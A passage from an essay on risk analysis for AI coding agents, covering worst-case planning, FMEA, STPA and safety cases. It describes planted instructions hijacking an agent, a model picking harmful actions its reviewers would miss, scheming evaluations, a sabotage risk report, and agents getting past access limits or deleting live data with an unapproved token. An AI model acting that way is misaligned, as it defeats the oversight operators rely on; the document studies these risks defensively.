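Leveson's objection is weaker for a coding agent than for a wiring mistake. Engineers who don't know about a design flaw have nothing to count, but a language model's behaviour varies from run to run, and the company can count the agent's destructive commands without knowing what causes them. The count holds only for the test conditions, and she is right that people change how they use a system and what they connect it to.

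She still considers likelihood, but indirectly. She proposes ranking hazards by the strength of the available controls. The strongest controls eliminate the cause through design, followed by those that reduce it, those that only detect and mitigate it, and finally those that rely only on training and procedures. This ranking replaces likelihood in the assessment, on the assumption that stronger controls make the hazard rarer. Engineers who use it therefore still judge how likely a hazard is, but they base that judgment on the design instead of failure records.

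### What people do with a low number

Even an accurate estimate can do harm if people relax when they hear it. Leveson thinks that overconfidence in the Titanic's safety most likely contributed to its excessive speed, the poor watch for icebergs and the shortage of lifeboats and drills. The company could make the same mistake. Its estimate of 0.052 losses a year assumes that the backups are unusable 1 time in 50. Suppose managers hear "about once in 19 years" and stop testing the backups, and the failure rate rises to 1 in 5. Then

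2.6 × 1/5 = 0.52 losses a year

or about one every two years. The estimate was right when the analysts made it, and the managers made it wrong by acting on it.

A risk matrix, a table that rates each danger by its severity and likelihood, can encourage the same neglect. The US military's version, which Leveson reproduces, rates both an improbable catastrophe and a frequent but negligible harm as "medium". A manager who deals with the highest-rated dangers first may take a long time to reach the catastrophe.

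Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, argues in *Worst Cases* (2005) for possibilistic thinking, in which people start from consequences and ask, for instance, what would happen if the power grid went down for six months. In an interview about the book, he compares this to buying life insurance, which nobody calls irrational even though the buyers think they will probably not die today. His later article *Possibilistic thinking* presents the idea as a complement to probabilistic thinking that emphasises consequences without ignoring likelihood.

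The insurance example is weaker than it looks, because both insurers and buyers take probabilities into account. Insurers set their premiums from death rates, and few buyers would pay ten times the going price. The example does show that a sensible person may pay for protection against an unlikely disaster, but Paté-Cornell's calculation with the owners' wealth gave the same result.

*Worst-Case Thinking* (Schneier, 2010) criticizes a cruder version of the idea, in which people imagine the worst outcome and act as if it were certain. Schneier, a security expert, says this is only half of a cost-benefit analysis and can support any position or its opposite. For example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but without the plant a power shortage might bring society to anarchy. Similarly, the company could argue against using the agent because it might delete the database, or for using it because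 a firm that refuses to use agents might lose all its customers to a faster rival. Clarke still considers likelihood, which avoids some of this criticism.

So the danger of neglect justifies a rule that the restore test must be run however low the estimated probability of failure. Estimating is still worthwhile, since it is how Rasmussen's team found out how much small coolant leaks mattered.

### Assume breach

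Computer security has a version of worst-case planning called "assume breach". Defenders assume that an attacker has already got past the outer defences, and ask what that attacker could reach. They give each credential access only to what its holder needs, watch for suspicious activity inside the network as well as at its edge, and rehearse removing an intruder. For the coding agent, they would assume that an attacker has planted instructions in a file it reads and that the agent is now following them.

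Past frequency is a poor guide here because attackers look for the weak point. If the filter catches every kind of deletion except one, and the agent almost never uses that one in its ordinary work, tests on ordinary tasks will show a miss rate close to zero. But an attacker who discovers the exception will use it every time, making the miss rate for that attacker 100%.

Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, express the contrast mathematically. They start from a list of states that a system can be in, each with a likelihood and a loss. If analysts treat the likelihoods as probabilities, they scale them to add up to 1 and calculate the expected loss. If they treat them as possibilities, they divide each by the largest, so that the likeliest state scores 1:

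possibility of a state = its likelihood ÷ the highest likelihood of any state

The sum of these scores has no meaning, so the analysts don't average them. They look for the worst loss among the states that are possible enough to take seriously.

One of the paper's examples is a small power grid that runs normally with a probability of 84.9%. It can also have a moderate blackout (10%, losing 15 megawatt-hours of supply), a large one (5%, losing 20) or a severe one (0.1%, losing 1,000). The expected loss is

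0.10 × 15 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 3.5 megawatt-hours

and the operator can afford to prevent one of the three.

| Blackout prevented | Expected loss remaining (MWh) | Worst loss remaining (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| Large | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Severe | 2.5 | 20 |

An operator should prevent the moderate blackout to minimize the expected loss, or the severe one to minimize the worst possible loss. If storms and worn equipment cause the blackouts, the expected loss is a reasonable guide, provided the town could cope with the severe one. But a saboteur who can choose between them will choose the severe one, so its 0.1% probability under ordinary conditions is then irrelevant.

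The worst-case method needs a cut-off, because otherwise it would always select the worst disaster anyone could imagine. The severe blackout has a possibility of 0.001 ÷ 0.849, or about 0.0012, so a cut-off of 0.001 keeps it in the analysis. Raising the cut-off to 0.002 excludes it. The worst remaining loss is then 20 megawatt-hours, and the operator should prevent the large blackout instead. Analysts who study attacks often set the limit as the number of components an attacker can disable at once. Eisenberg and Alderson point out that slightly changing that number can make completely different components look critical.

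The choice of cut-off is a judgement about likelihood, and so is Wildavsky's choice of the most likely dangers. The main objection to planning without estimates, that it relies on implicit ones, is therefore correct. But a rough judgement may be enough. To decide on a backup, the company only has to know whether the chance of needing it is high enough to justify its cost.

Adversarial reasoning also doesn't suit every failure. An agent that misreads its instructions isn't searching for the most harmful mistake, so the company can use averages to plan for its errors. But some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, apply worst-case reasoning to the model itself. If a model were trying to get a harmful action past ten human reviewers, it would look for one that all ten would misjudge, so their success rate on ordinary actions would be a poor guide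 to whether they would catch it.

### One preparation for several failures

A shared preparation can be worth buying even when the company knows every probability exactly. Suppose five unrelated causes could each destroy the live database along with its ordinary backups: the agent, an intruder, an angry employee, a fire at the hosting company and a billing dispute that closes the account. Each has a 1% chance of happening in a year, and the loss would cost £1 million. The expected loss from each cause is £10,000 a year, so a separate backup at £20,000 looks too expensive to anyone who considers the causes one at a time. But the chance that at least one of them happens is

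1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

The expected loss from all five is therefore about £49,000, and the backup is a bargain. A careful analyst would also add up the causes, so the example is an objection only to estimating failures one at a time. But the backup would also protect against a sixth cause that nobody has thought of, which an analyst could only include in the sum as a guess.

One preparation can cover different failures only if they do the same kind of damage. Railway's snapshots covered deleted volumes but not data erased inside a database. Last night's backup doesn't help if an agent has been corrupting records for months, because the backup contains the corrupted records.

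People who want crisis preparedness to become a branch of AI governance make the same argument about governments, which they think focus too much on preventing AI disasters and too little on what to do when prevention fails. One of their examples is the July 2024 outage, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial firms around the world. An AI emergency might look similar at first, and officials might not know for some time whether they were dealing with a malfunction, an attack or an ordinary outage. Whatever the cause, they would need to know whom to call in other countries, who has the legal power to order a shutdown, and how to reach the public if false messages are spreading.

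The argument relies mostly on analogies with disaster relief and pandemic planning, where responders have time they might not have with a fast-moving AI system. The cause of a failure also matters more as the response goes on. The Future Society, a nonprofit that has called for an AI emergency playbook, distinguishes among safety and reliability failures, security breaches, and malicious use. Officials might stop a malfunctioning model by shutting it down, but that would not stop a stolen copy.

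### OpenAI's planning assumption

OpenAI has used this kind of reasoning about its own models. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), the company said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cybersecurity capability. "High" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using flaws nobody has yet patched, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial plants.

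OpenAI had evidence for choosing this danger. Its models' scores had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, which are contests in breaking into computers set up for the purpose. The company expected the trend to continue, so it used that forecast to choose its assumption and began preparing without waiting for each new model's results. It described layers of safeguards, including access controls, limits on outgoing connections, monitoring, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and outside experts who try to get past all the defences together. It conceded that no system could completely prevent misuse without severely hampering the people who defend computers. If the assumption proved wrong, some of those defenders would face needless restrictions for a while, whereas wrongly assuming that a model was harmless could let attackers use it before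 the safeguards were ready.

Later models did reach High. This is only mild support for planning by assumption, since that result could already be expected from the scores. In August 2026 the company faced a harder case with an unreleased model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of preliminary tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next threshold, "Critical". A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The company had not established that Astra could do this, and it gave no probability. It still paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, introduced isolated test environments and monitored every use of the model as an agent.

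A company that acted on every danger it could not rule out would never finish a model. OpenAI acted on one that its own test results had made plausible.

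## Hazard analysis without probabilities

A company can make a specific plan only for a failure that somebody has thought of. Hazard analysis is an organised search for possible failures, and much of it needs no probabilities. Besides fault trees, engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they go through the parts of a system and work out how each could fail. They also use STPA, Leveson's method, in which they start from the losses they want to avoid and look for commands that could lead to those losses.

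### FMEA and its priority score

An FMEA is a table. Engineers divide the system into parts, note what each part is for, and list the ways it could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. They then score each failure and decide what to do about it. For the coding agent, three of the rows might look like this, with invented scores on scales from 1 to 10:

| Part | Failure | Effect | How the company would notice | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
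|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Deletes the production database, mistaking it for a test copy | Customer records disappear, perhaps for good | The application stops working at once | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Agent | Starts a query that ties up the database | Pages load slowly for an hour | Customers complain | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| Backup job | Writes files that nobody can restore | None, until somebody needs a backup | Only through a restore test | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

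A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice. The last column is the usual priority score:

priority = severity × occurrence × detection

The unusable backup ranks highest, which is useful to know because people who think mainly about dramatic failures might overlook it. But each row covers a single failure, and the company permanently loses its records only if the deletion and the unusable backup coincide. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes this focus on single failures as a general limitation of FMEA, and notes that fault trees, which handle combinations, can compensate for it.

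Occurrence is a likelihood converted to a rank, so anyone who uses the priority score is still estimating probability. The conversion also loses information. Sulaman and colleagues used scales from 1 to 5, on which an occurrence of 1 meant a probability of 0.01% and a 5 meant 50%. Going from 1 to 5 raises the probability 5,000-fold but the priority score only fivefold.

Very different failures can also get the same score. In the table above, losing the database (9 × 2 × 2) and an hour of slow pages (3 × 4 × 3) both score 36. Three scales of 1 to 10 allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different scores, so ties are common. When Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car's collision-avoidance system, they gave 36 to both a failure to recognise obstacles (3 × 3 × 4) and an engine controller that stayed active when it should have switched off (4 × 3 × 3).

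The lowest score in their analysis, 15, was for an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors. They gave this attack the highest severity rating but the lowest occurrence rating, and they call the resulting score misleading. The company can avoid the worst of these problems by addressing every failure of top severity regardless of its score, but it is then ranking by consequence and hardly needs to multiply the ratings.

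### The four steps of STPA

Accidents can happen even when no part has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The cars moved with their engines off while on the ferries, so the devices disabled them all, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An engineer who checked the cars part by part would have found every part working.

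STPA is meant to catch such cases. Its users treat safety as a matter of control, in which people and machines give commands, receive feedback and sometimes get either one wrong. They begin by listing the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the coding agent the list might be:

- Loss 1: the company permanently loses customer records
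- Loss 2: customers cannot use the service
- Hazard 1: production data is missing or wrong (losses 1 and 2)
- Hazard 2: the company has no recent copy of the data that it can restore (loss 1)

"The agent confuses test with production" is a possible cause of hazard 1, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out at this stage so that analysts don't settle on the familiar ones, and they suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, such as "production data must stay complete and correct". They can add a second constraint for when the first fails, such as "if production data goes missing or wrong, the company must notice and restore it". These second constraints outline a contingency plan, which the analysts have written without estimating how often they will need it.

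The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and how they learn the result. A simple version for the agent has two levels:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands it can give | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Agent | Set a task, approve or reject a command, stop the agent | The agent's request and explanation |
| Agent | Database | Read, write, delete | Query results and error messages |

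Each controller also has a process model, which is the picture of the system it uses to decide what to do. The table already shows a weakness in the operator's process model, because everything the operator knows about the database comes from the agent the operator is supposed to be checking.

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give the command, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The fourth applies only to commands that last for some time.

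| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Badly timed | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves a command | Operator refuses a restore while the database is down | Operator approves the deletion of live data | Operator approves a change before the backup has finished | Approval for one task stays valid for the next |
| Operator stops the agent | Operator lets it run while it deletes records | Operator stops it halfway through moving records, leaving some in neither place | Operator stops it after the deletion | Operator lets it restart before anyone has found the cause |
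| Agent deletes data | Agent leaves old copies until the disk fills and the database stops | Agent deletes live data | Agent deletes the old copy before checking the new one | Agent carries on past the test records into live ones |

The first entry is easy to miss because refusing a command feels safe. The analysts include an entry even if a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard might fail. Leveson and Thomas call STPA "a worst-case analysis method", and at this stage its users don't try to judge which entries are likely.

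The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. In the case of the operator who approves the deletion of live data, the agent is working in the test environment, hits an error and tries to clear it by deleting a storage volume. The volume's name doesn't show that it holds live data. The agent asks for approval to remove unused test storage, and the approval screen shows the command and this explanation but not the volume's environment. The operator has approved dozens of similar requests that day and approves this one.

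No component has broken in this scenario. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, another of Leveson and Thomas's examples, was similar. The spacecraft's sensors produced a false touchdown signal as its legs unfolded, and the software responded by shutting off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The analysts can now write a design requirement:

*Before the operator can approve a deletion, the approval screen must show which environment the target belongs to and how many live records it holds. The screen must take both facts from the hosting company's records, not from the agent. If it cannot get them, the operator cannot approve the deletion.*

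The last sentence makes the approval step fail-closed, which means the activity stops when the safety mechanism breaks. Engineers can test the requirement by giving a dummy production volume a misleading name and requesting its deletion.

A second group of scenarios covers correct commands that have no effect. The operator might reject the deletion, but the agent could still carry it out with a token that the hosting company accepts without approval. A token without permission to delete would help here, but a better approval screen would not.

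The method suits a trained model less well than a lander. *RL-STPA* (2026), a paper on systems trained by trial and error, argues that the method's steps assume engineered components, so analysts have to reinterpret them for neural networks. The coding agent's decision logic is opaque, so most of the requirements apply to the things around the agent, such as its credentials and the approval screen.

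### What analysts have found in AI systems

Researchers have mostly used STPA on AI to study loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. In December 2025, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce published a set of prompts for the fourth step of STPA in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. (STAMP is the theory of accidents on which STPA is based.) The paper describes a simple loop in which people control a process that contains an AI, and lists features of AI that could cause trouble at each point in the loop. For instance, the AI may process information faster than its controllers, know more than they do, or be so valuable that they come to depend on it.

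They expect bad timing and wrong duration to be particularly hard to handle because an AI can act much faster than a person. At PocketOS, an operator would have had nine seconds to give the stop command.

The prompts cover only systems already in operation. Barrett and colleagues left out groups of AI agents, AI that changes its own training, and people who deliberately undermine the controls. They also did not compare their prompts with any other method. Analysts can use the prompts as a checklist of places to look for failures, but not to estimate how often those failures occur.

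*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) is closer to the running example. It analyses a coding agent at work inside an imaginary frontier AI laboratory based on public documents. The researchers considered a quantitative model but rejected it because nobody has an accepted way to divide loss of control into steps, there are no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. One of the four researchers works at SaferAI, which builds quantitative models of cyber attacks, so their objection is to quantifying this particular risk. They also set FMEA aside because it deals with parts one at a time.

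Carlucci and colleagues used three methods instead. The first was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), in which analysts read the description of a planned system and look for gaps in who controls what. The team found about 50 such gaps. The laboratories' published documents and the relevant law describe four jobs without naming anyone to do them: maintaining the rules on access, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, pausing or restricting the AI, and reporting incidents. The documents give someone the authority to extend a model's use, but give nobody the authority to cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the laboratories may have people doing these jobs without saying so. But outsiders can't check, and a contingency plan is of little use if nobody knows who should carry it out.

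Their STPA modeled a control hierarchy with an oversight team at the top, followed by a software engineer, the agent, and the company's code. The unsafe command they highlight is an order to stop the agent that comes only after the agent has produced something harmful. In one scenario, the oversight team sees that it has to act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In another, the warning is stuck in a queue. A more accurate alarm would not help in either case.

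The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), is used to find how ordinary work can go wrong when several activities vary at once, each within acceptable limits. Applying it produced four patterns.

Safeguards can weaken gradually. Exceptions to the access rules pile up, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more code to get through. The pressure to work faster affects all of these together, so safeguards that look independent can weaken at the same time, a slow form of common-cause failure. A new model can cause the same problem suddenly, because the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. The agent's own work can also come to dominate the code and its tests, so that reviewers end up judging new work against the agent's earlier work. Finally, reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code tend to confirm the explanation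 instead of assessing the code for themselves, as the operator at the approval screen did.

These patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of them occurs. FRAM is meant for observing people at work, and they had only documents describing how the work is supposed to be done. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to evade the controls. They discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. A laboratory could check for the drift pattern using data it probably already records, such as the number and age of access exceptions, the time from alarm to intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer.

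*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) likewise found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss, and recommends using it to check the coverage of existing safety work.

### How much the methods miss

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Other researchers have had more mixed results.

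In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students look for software safety requirements in three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, on a different system each time.

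| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 |

STPA did best but took longest. Its lead over FMEA in requirements found shrinks from about 36% to about 10% when measured per minute of work. The students were mostly new to safety analysis, and each figure is an average of only three group reports. The first column adds up to 100%, so it gives each method's share of everything the students wrote down and doesn't measure how many requirements all of them missed.

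The comparison by Sulaman and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the handbook's claim. One researcher applied STPA to the car's collision-avoidance system and found 22 hazards, and another applied FMEA and found 21. Both methods found 13 of the same hazards, while 9 were found only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. The split depends on how one counts, because some of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two from the FMEA. The two analyses took about the same time. STPA gave more detailed causes and FMEA found more failures of individual components, but neither found any human errors. Some of the differences may come from the analysts, since each method had only one. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had five years in research.

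These figures allow a rough estimate of what both analysts missed. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Here the overlap between the two lists does the same job:

21 × 22 ÷ 13 ≈ 36 hazards in all

Together the two methods found 30 hazards, so by this estimate both missed about six. The calculation assumes that a hazard found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. But both methods tend to find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. They therefore probably missed more than six, even though the system was fairly simple and two experienced people had examined it.

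*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. With such a structure, analysts can show that they have considered every command in the diagram in all four ways, but not that the diagram is complete. The two-level diagram for the coding agent has no line from the agent to the hosting company, so an analyst who worked through it perfectly would still miss a deletion that took that route. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique that guarantees a full list.

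### Judgement, labour and long lists

The results depend heavily on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other people working from the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements visible to a reviewer, not remove them. People who estimate probabilities also disagree, but they can find where by comparing their figures, while analysts with different diagrams first have to work out where they disagree.

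The work also grows quickly with the number of commands. Three commands gave 12 entries for the coding agent. A fuller model with 30 commands would have up to 120 entries, and at five scenarios each, analysts would have to write and review up to 600 scenarios. Focusing on the worst losses makes this more manageable. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be a good result for the effort, though the judgement was made in hindsight.

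Language models can write parts of a hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose scenarios and another group them, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) regards cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. It describes an analysis tool built on a language model and then applies STPA to the tool. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, a report released with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A company that used such a tool on its coding agent would have to check the tool as well as the agent.

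The analysis leaves the company with a long, unranked list. STPA's four steps don't include ranking, which a guide from the Finnish research centre VTT treats as an extension. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, but almost every entry in the coding agent's table can lead to the permanent loss of customer records. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their findings unranked, because public documents contain no frequency data and any figures would have looked better founded than they were. Touzet and colleagues object that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs.

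The company can add the environment to the approval screen without a probability estimate, because the change takes little work. Before hiring a second person to review every deletion, it would want to know how often operators approve requests they haven't properly read. It could find out by mixing harmless test requests in with the real ones.

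## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

The company with the coding agent now has an estimate of about 0.052 unrecoverable losses a year, a plan for restoring the database and a long list of hazards. Its managers still have to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use. The estimate may come from filter tests that left out the dangerous commands, and the plan may depend on a backup that the agent can delete. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people who write one use estimates and plans as evidence, but they must also explain why that evidence justifies the conclusion, so that a sceptical outsider can see which step to challenge.

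### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the company can restore its database within four hours". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as the log of a timed restore. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a rule that links what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating. An assumption is something the safety case relies on without showing it, for instance that the database won't grow much before the case expires.

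A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. For example, if the engineers timed their restore on a small test database, the log is accurate but doesn't support the claim about the full database. Careful authors look for defeaters themselves, write them down, and either answer them or admit that they can't.

People often leave out the argument that connects a safety case's evidence to its claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for frontier AI that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The framework doesn't explain why a system with those test results couldn't carry out an attack that nobody had thought to test.

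Engineers usually draw a large safety case as a diagram. They put the main claim at the top and break it into smaller claims below, until each is narrow enough to support with a piece of evidence. Goal Structuring Notation is a common style for these diagrams. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

### A small case for the coding agent

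Suppose the company's owners will accept at most one permanent loss of customer records per hundred years of use, or 0.01 a year. The engineers draft a case from one probability estimate and one tested recovery plan:

| Part | What the engineers write |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Until 30 June, this version of the agent can work on the production database with fewer than 0.01 expected permanent losses a year |
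| Supporting claim A | About 2.6 of its destructive commands a year will get past the filter |
| Evidence for A | Counts of destructive commands and filter misses in tests |
| Supporting claim B | The company can restore the database after any of them |
| Evidence for B | On 3 March two engineers followed the recovery plan and restored the full database in three hours |
| Argument | The company loses records permanently only if a command gets past the filter and the restore then fails |
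| Assumption | Every command the agent sends goes through the filter |

A reviewer needs only a calculator to find a problem. To keep losses below 0.01 a year, restores may fail no more often than

0.01 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 0.0038, or about 1 time in 260

One successful restore is far from enough to show that, and the company itself estimates that 1 in 50 backups is unusable. Even if the estimate is accurate and the plan works, together they don't support the claim.

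So the engineers add a second copy with another provider. If each copy is unusable 1 time in 50 and the two fail independently, the company can expect

2.6 × 1/50 × 1/50 ≈ 0.001 losses a year

This is well within the limit, but the case now depends on the two copies failing independently. Suppose the reviewer learns that one nightly job writes both. A fault in that job would ruin both copies, and the rate could be as high as the original 0.052. The engineers can answer this defeater by making the second copy with different software and practising a restore from it.

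The reviewer then finds that the assumption in the table is false, because the agent holds a token that the hosting company accepts directly. The engineers replace the token with one that can't delete storage volumes. Gradual corruption is harder to deal with, since it would reach both copies. The engineers have no evidence about corruption, so they narrow the main claim to losses from deletion and stop the agent from editing customer records until they have a separate safety case for editing.

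Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, saw a similar effect when they worked through a case for RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write their software. Checking the argument led the team to change the system and the decision as well as the case. They had to consider, among other things, how long the company would take to respond after detecting a problem, and whether the agent might become more capable during the period the claim covered. They also had to deal with code in robots already shipped, which would keep running in other people's factories even if RobotCorp withdrew the agent in an afternoon.

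A customer like RobotCorp knows little about the model itself. Barrett and colleagues think the model's developer should supply a "component" safety case that customers can build on, as a maker of aircraft parts might. They say frontier developers do not currently offer one. The coding company therefore has to write a case that holds even if the agent behaves badly, and most of its evidence will be about tokens and backups.

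### From reactors to robotaxis

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The offshore oil industry followed after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended safety cases, and regulations in 1992 required operators to produce them.

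The regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the platform best, argues that the platform meets it. Under detailed rules, an operator can comply with every rule and still run a dangerous platform, because no rule covers its particular danger. But safety cases require the regulator to have staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one, which is harder than checking compliance with rules.

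British safety regulation also requires whoever is responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They may stop only when a further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. If this rule applied to the company's data, it would be stricter than comparing cost with expected loss. A separate backup at £80,000 a year costs more than the £52,000 of losses it would prevent, but not grossly more, so the company would probably have to buy it.

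Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP could help with a problem peculiar to frontier AI. If a model has even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, both the severity and the risk appear to be infinite. It's hard to see how ALARP solves this, because no precaution's cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit of preventing an infinite loss. Somebody still has to put a finite value on the loss or decide what probability of it is tolerable.

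Self-driving cars needed their own standard because older car-safety standards were written for cars with human drivers. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020. Under UL 4600, a developer writes a safety case for the vehicle and an independent assessor examines it. The developer must consider long lists of hazards and common mistakes, partly to avoid overlooking what earlier developers missed. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles.

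UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that would show that a claim in the safety case has become false. For the coding agent, one indicator could be the number of destructive commands that get past the filter. If ten get past in one month, when the engineers expected about 2.6 a year, the case is wrong even if the company restored the data every time. Tracking these indicators during daily operation lets engineers learn of a bad assumption before they lose the database.

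Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, described its method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The main claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from car-safety standards. Waymo's engineers divide hazards into three groups, based on whether they come from the vehicle's hardware and software design, from how it drives when nothing has broken, or from running the service. They set acceptance criteria for these and use several kinds of evidence, including predicted collision rates and simulated emergencies in which they compare the software with an attentive human driver. They also assess the argument and the evidence separately, because a case can be badly reasoned even if its test data are sound.

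Waymo's method therefore includes probability estimates but doesn't judge safety by one overall crash rate alone. The company published the method but not the complete safety case, so outsiders can see the kinds of evidence its engineers consider but can't check their reasoning for a particular release.

### First attempts for frontier models

In 2024 several groups proposed using safety cases for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called on developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In early 2025 Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety Cases*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that safety cases could help companies keep the safety commitments they had made in May 2024.

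Anthropic published three outlines of safety cases in 2024, stressing that they were only sketches. It said a full case could run to hundreds of pages and would ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. On that view, a safety case is meant to justify a probability estimate, not replace it. In 2025 the company went further and published a "sabotage risk report" on a model already in use. It argued that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by working against people was very low but not zero. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

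Google DeepMind's main example, also from 2025, concerns scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who control it. DeepMind's researchers argued that their models couldn't scheme well enough to cause serious harm, because they did poorly on tests of the necessary abilities, such as avoiding detection. This is an inability argument, which is convenient because the developer doesn't have to establish the model's goals. But the argument fails as soon as a model passes the tests, and models have improved quickly since 2025.

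Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case, which adds up to about four months of one person's time. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they first read the case independently and noted their concerns, then checked its scope and logic. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments for a different conclusion, and developed the three most promising. A company could do such a review for an important model, but it would struggle to repeat it for every update.

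Feakins and colleagues think these early safety cases start too late. Most are based on tests of a finished model, which is judged safe to release because the tests found nothing badly wrong. An aircraft maker also tests its planes, but it bases its safety case on decisions made throughout the design and keeps revising the case until the aircraft leaves service. A similar case for a frontier model would start with choices about training data and continue after release. A developer that waits until the end has already spent the money and has a strong incentive to accept the result.

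### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, addresses part of that criticism because it applies while a model is still learning. It followed several recent incidents at the company in which agents got past the limits on what they could reach. Under the proposal, developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using a grading system that rewards good results.

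The guidelines cover the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers should check that tasks and graders don't reward cheating, track whether the model recognises tests, and repeatedly attack their own sandboxes (closed computing environments) to find gaps. They should also keep unalterable records of the agents' actions. Many of these measures prepare for failure. For example, investigators will need the records after an escape, even though keeping them doesn't make an escape less likely.

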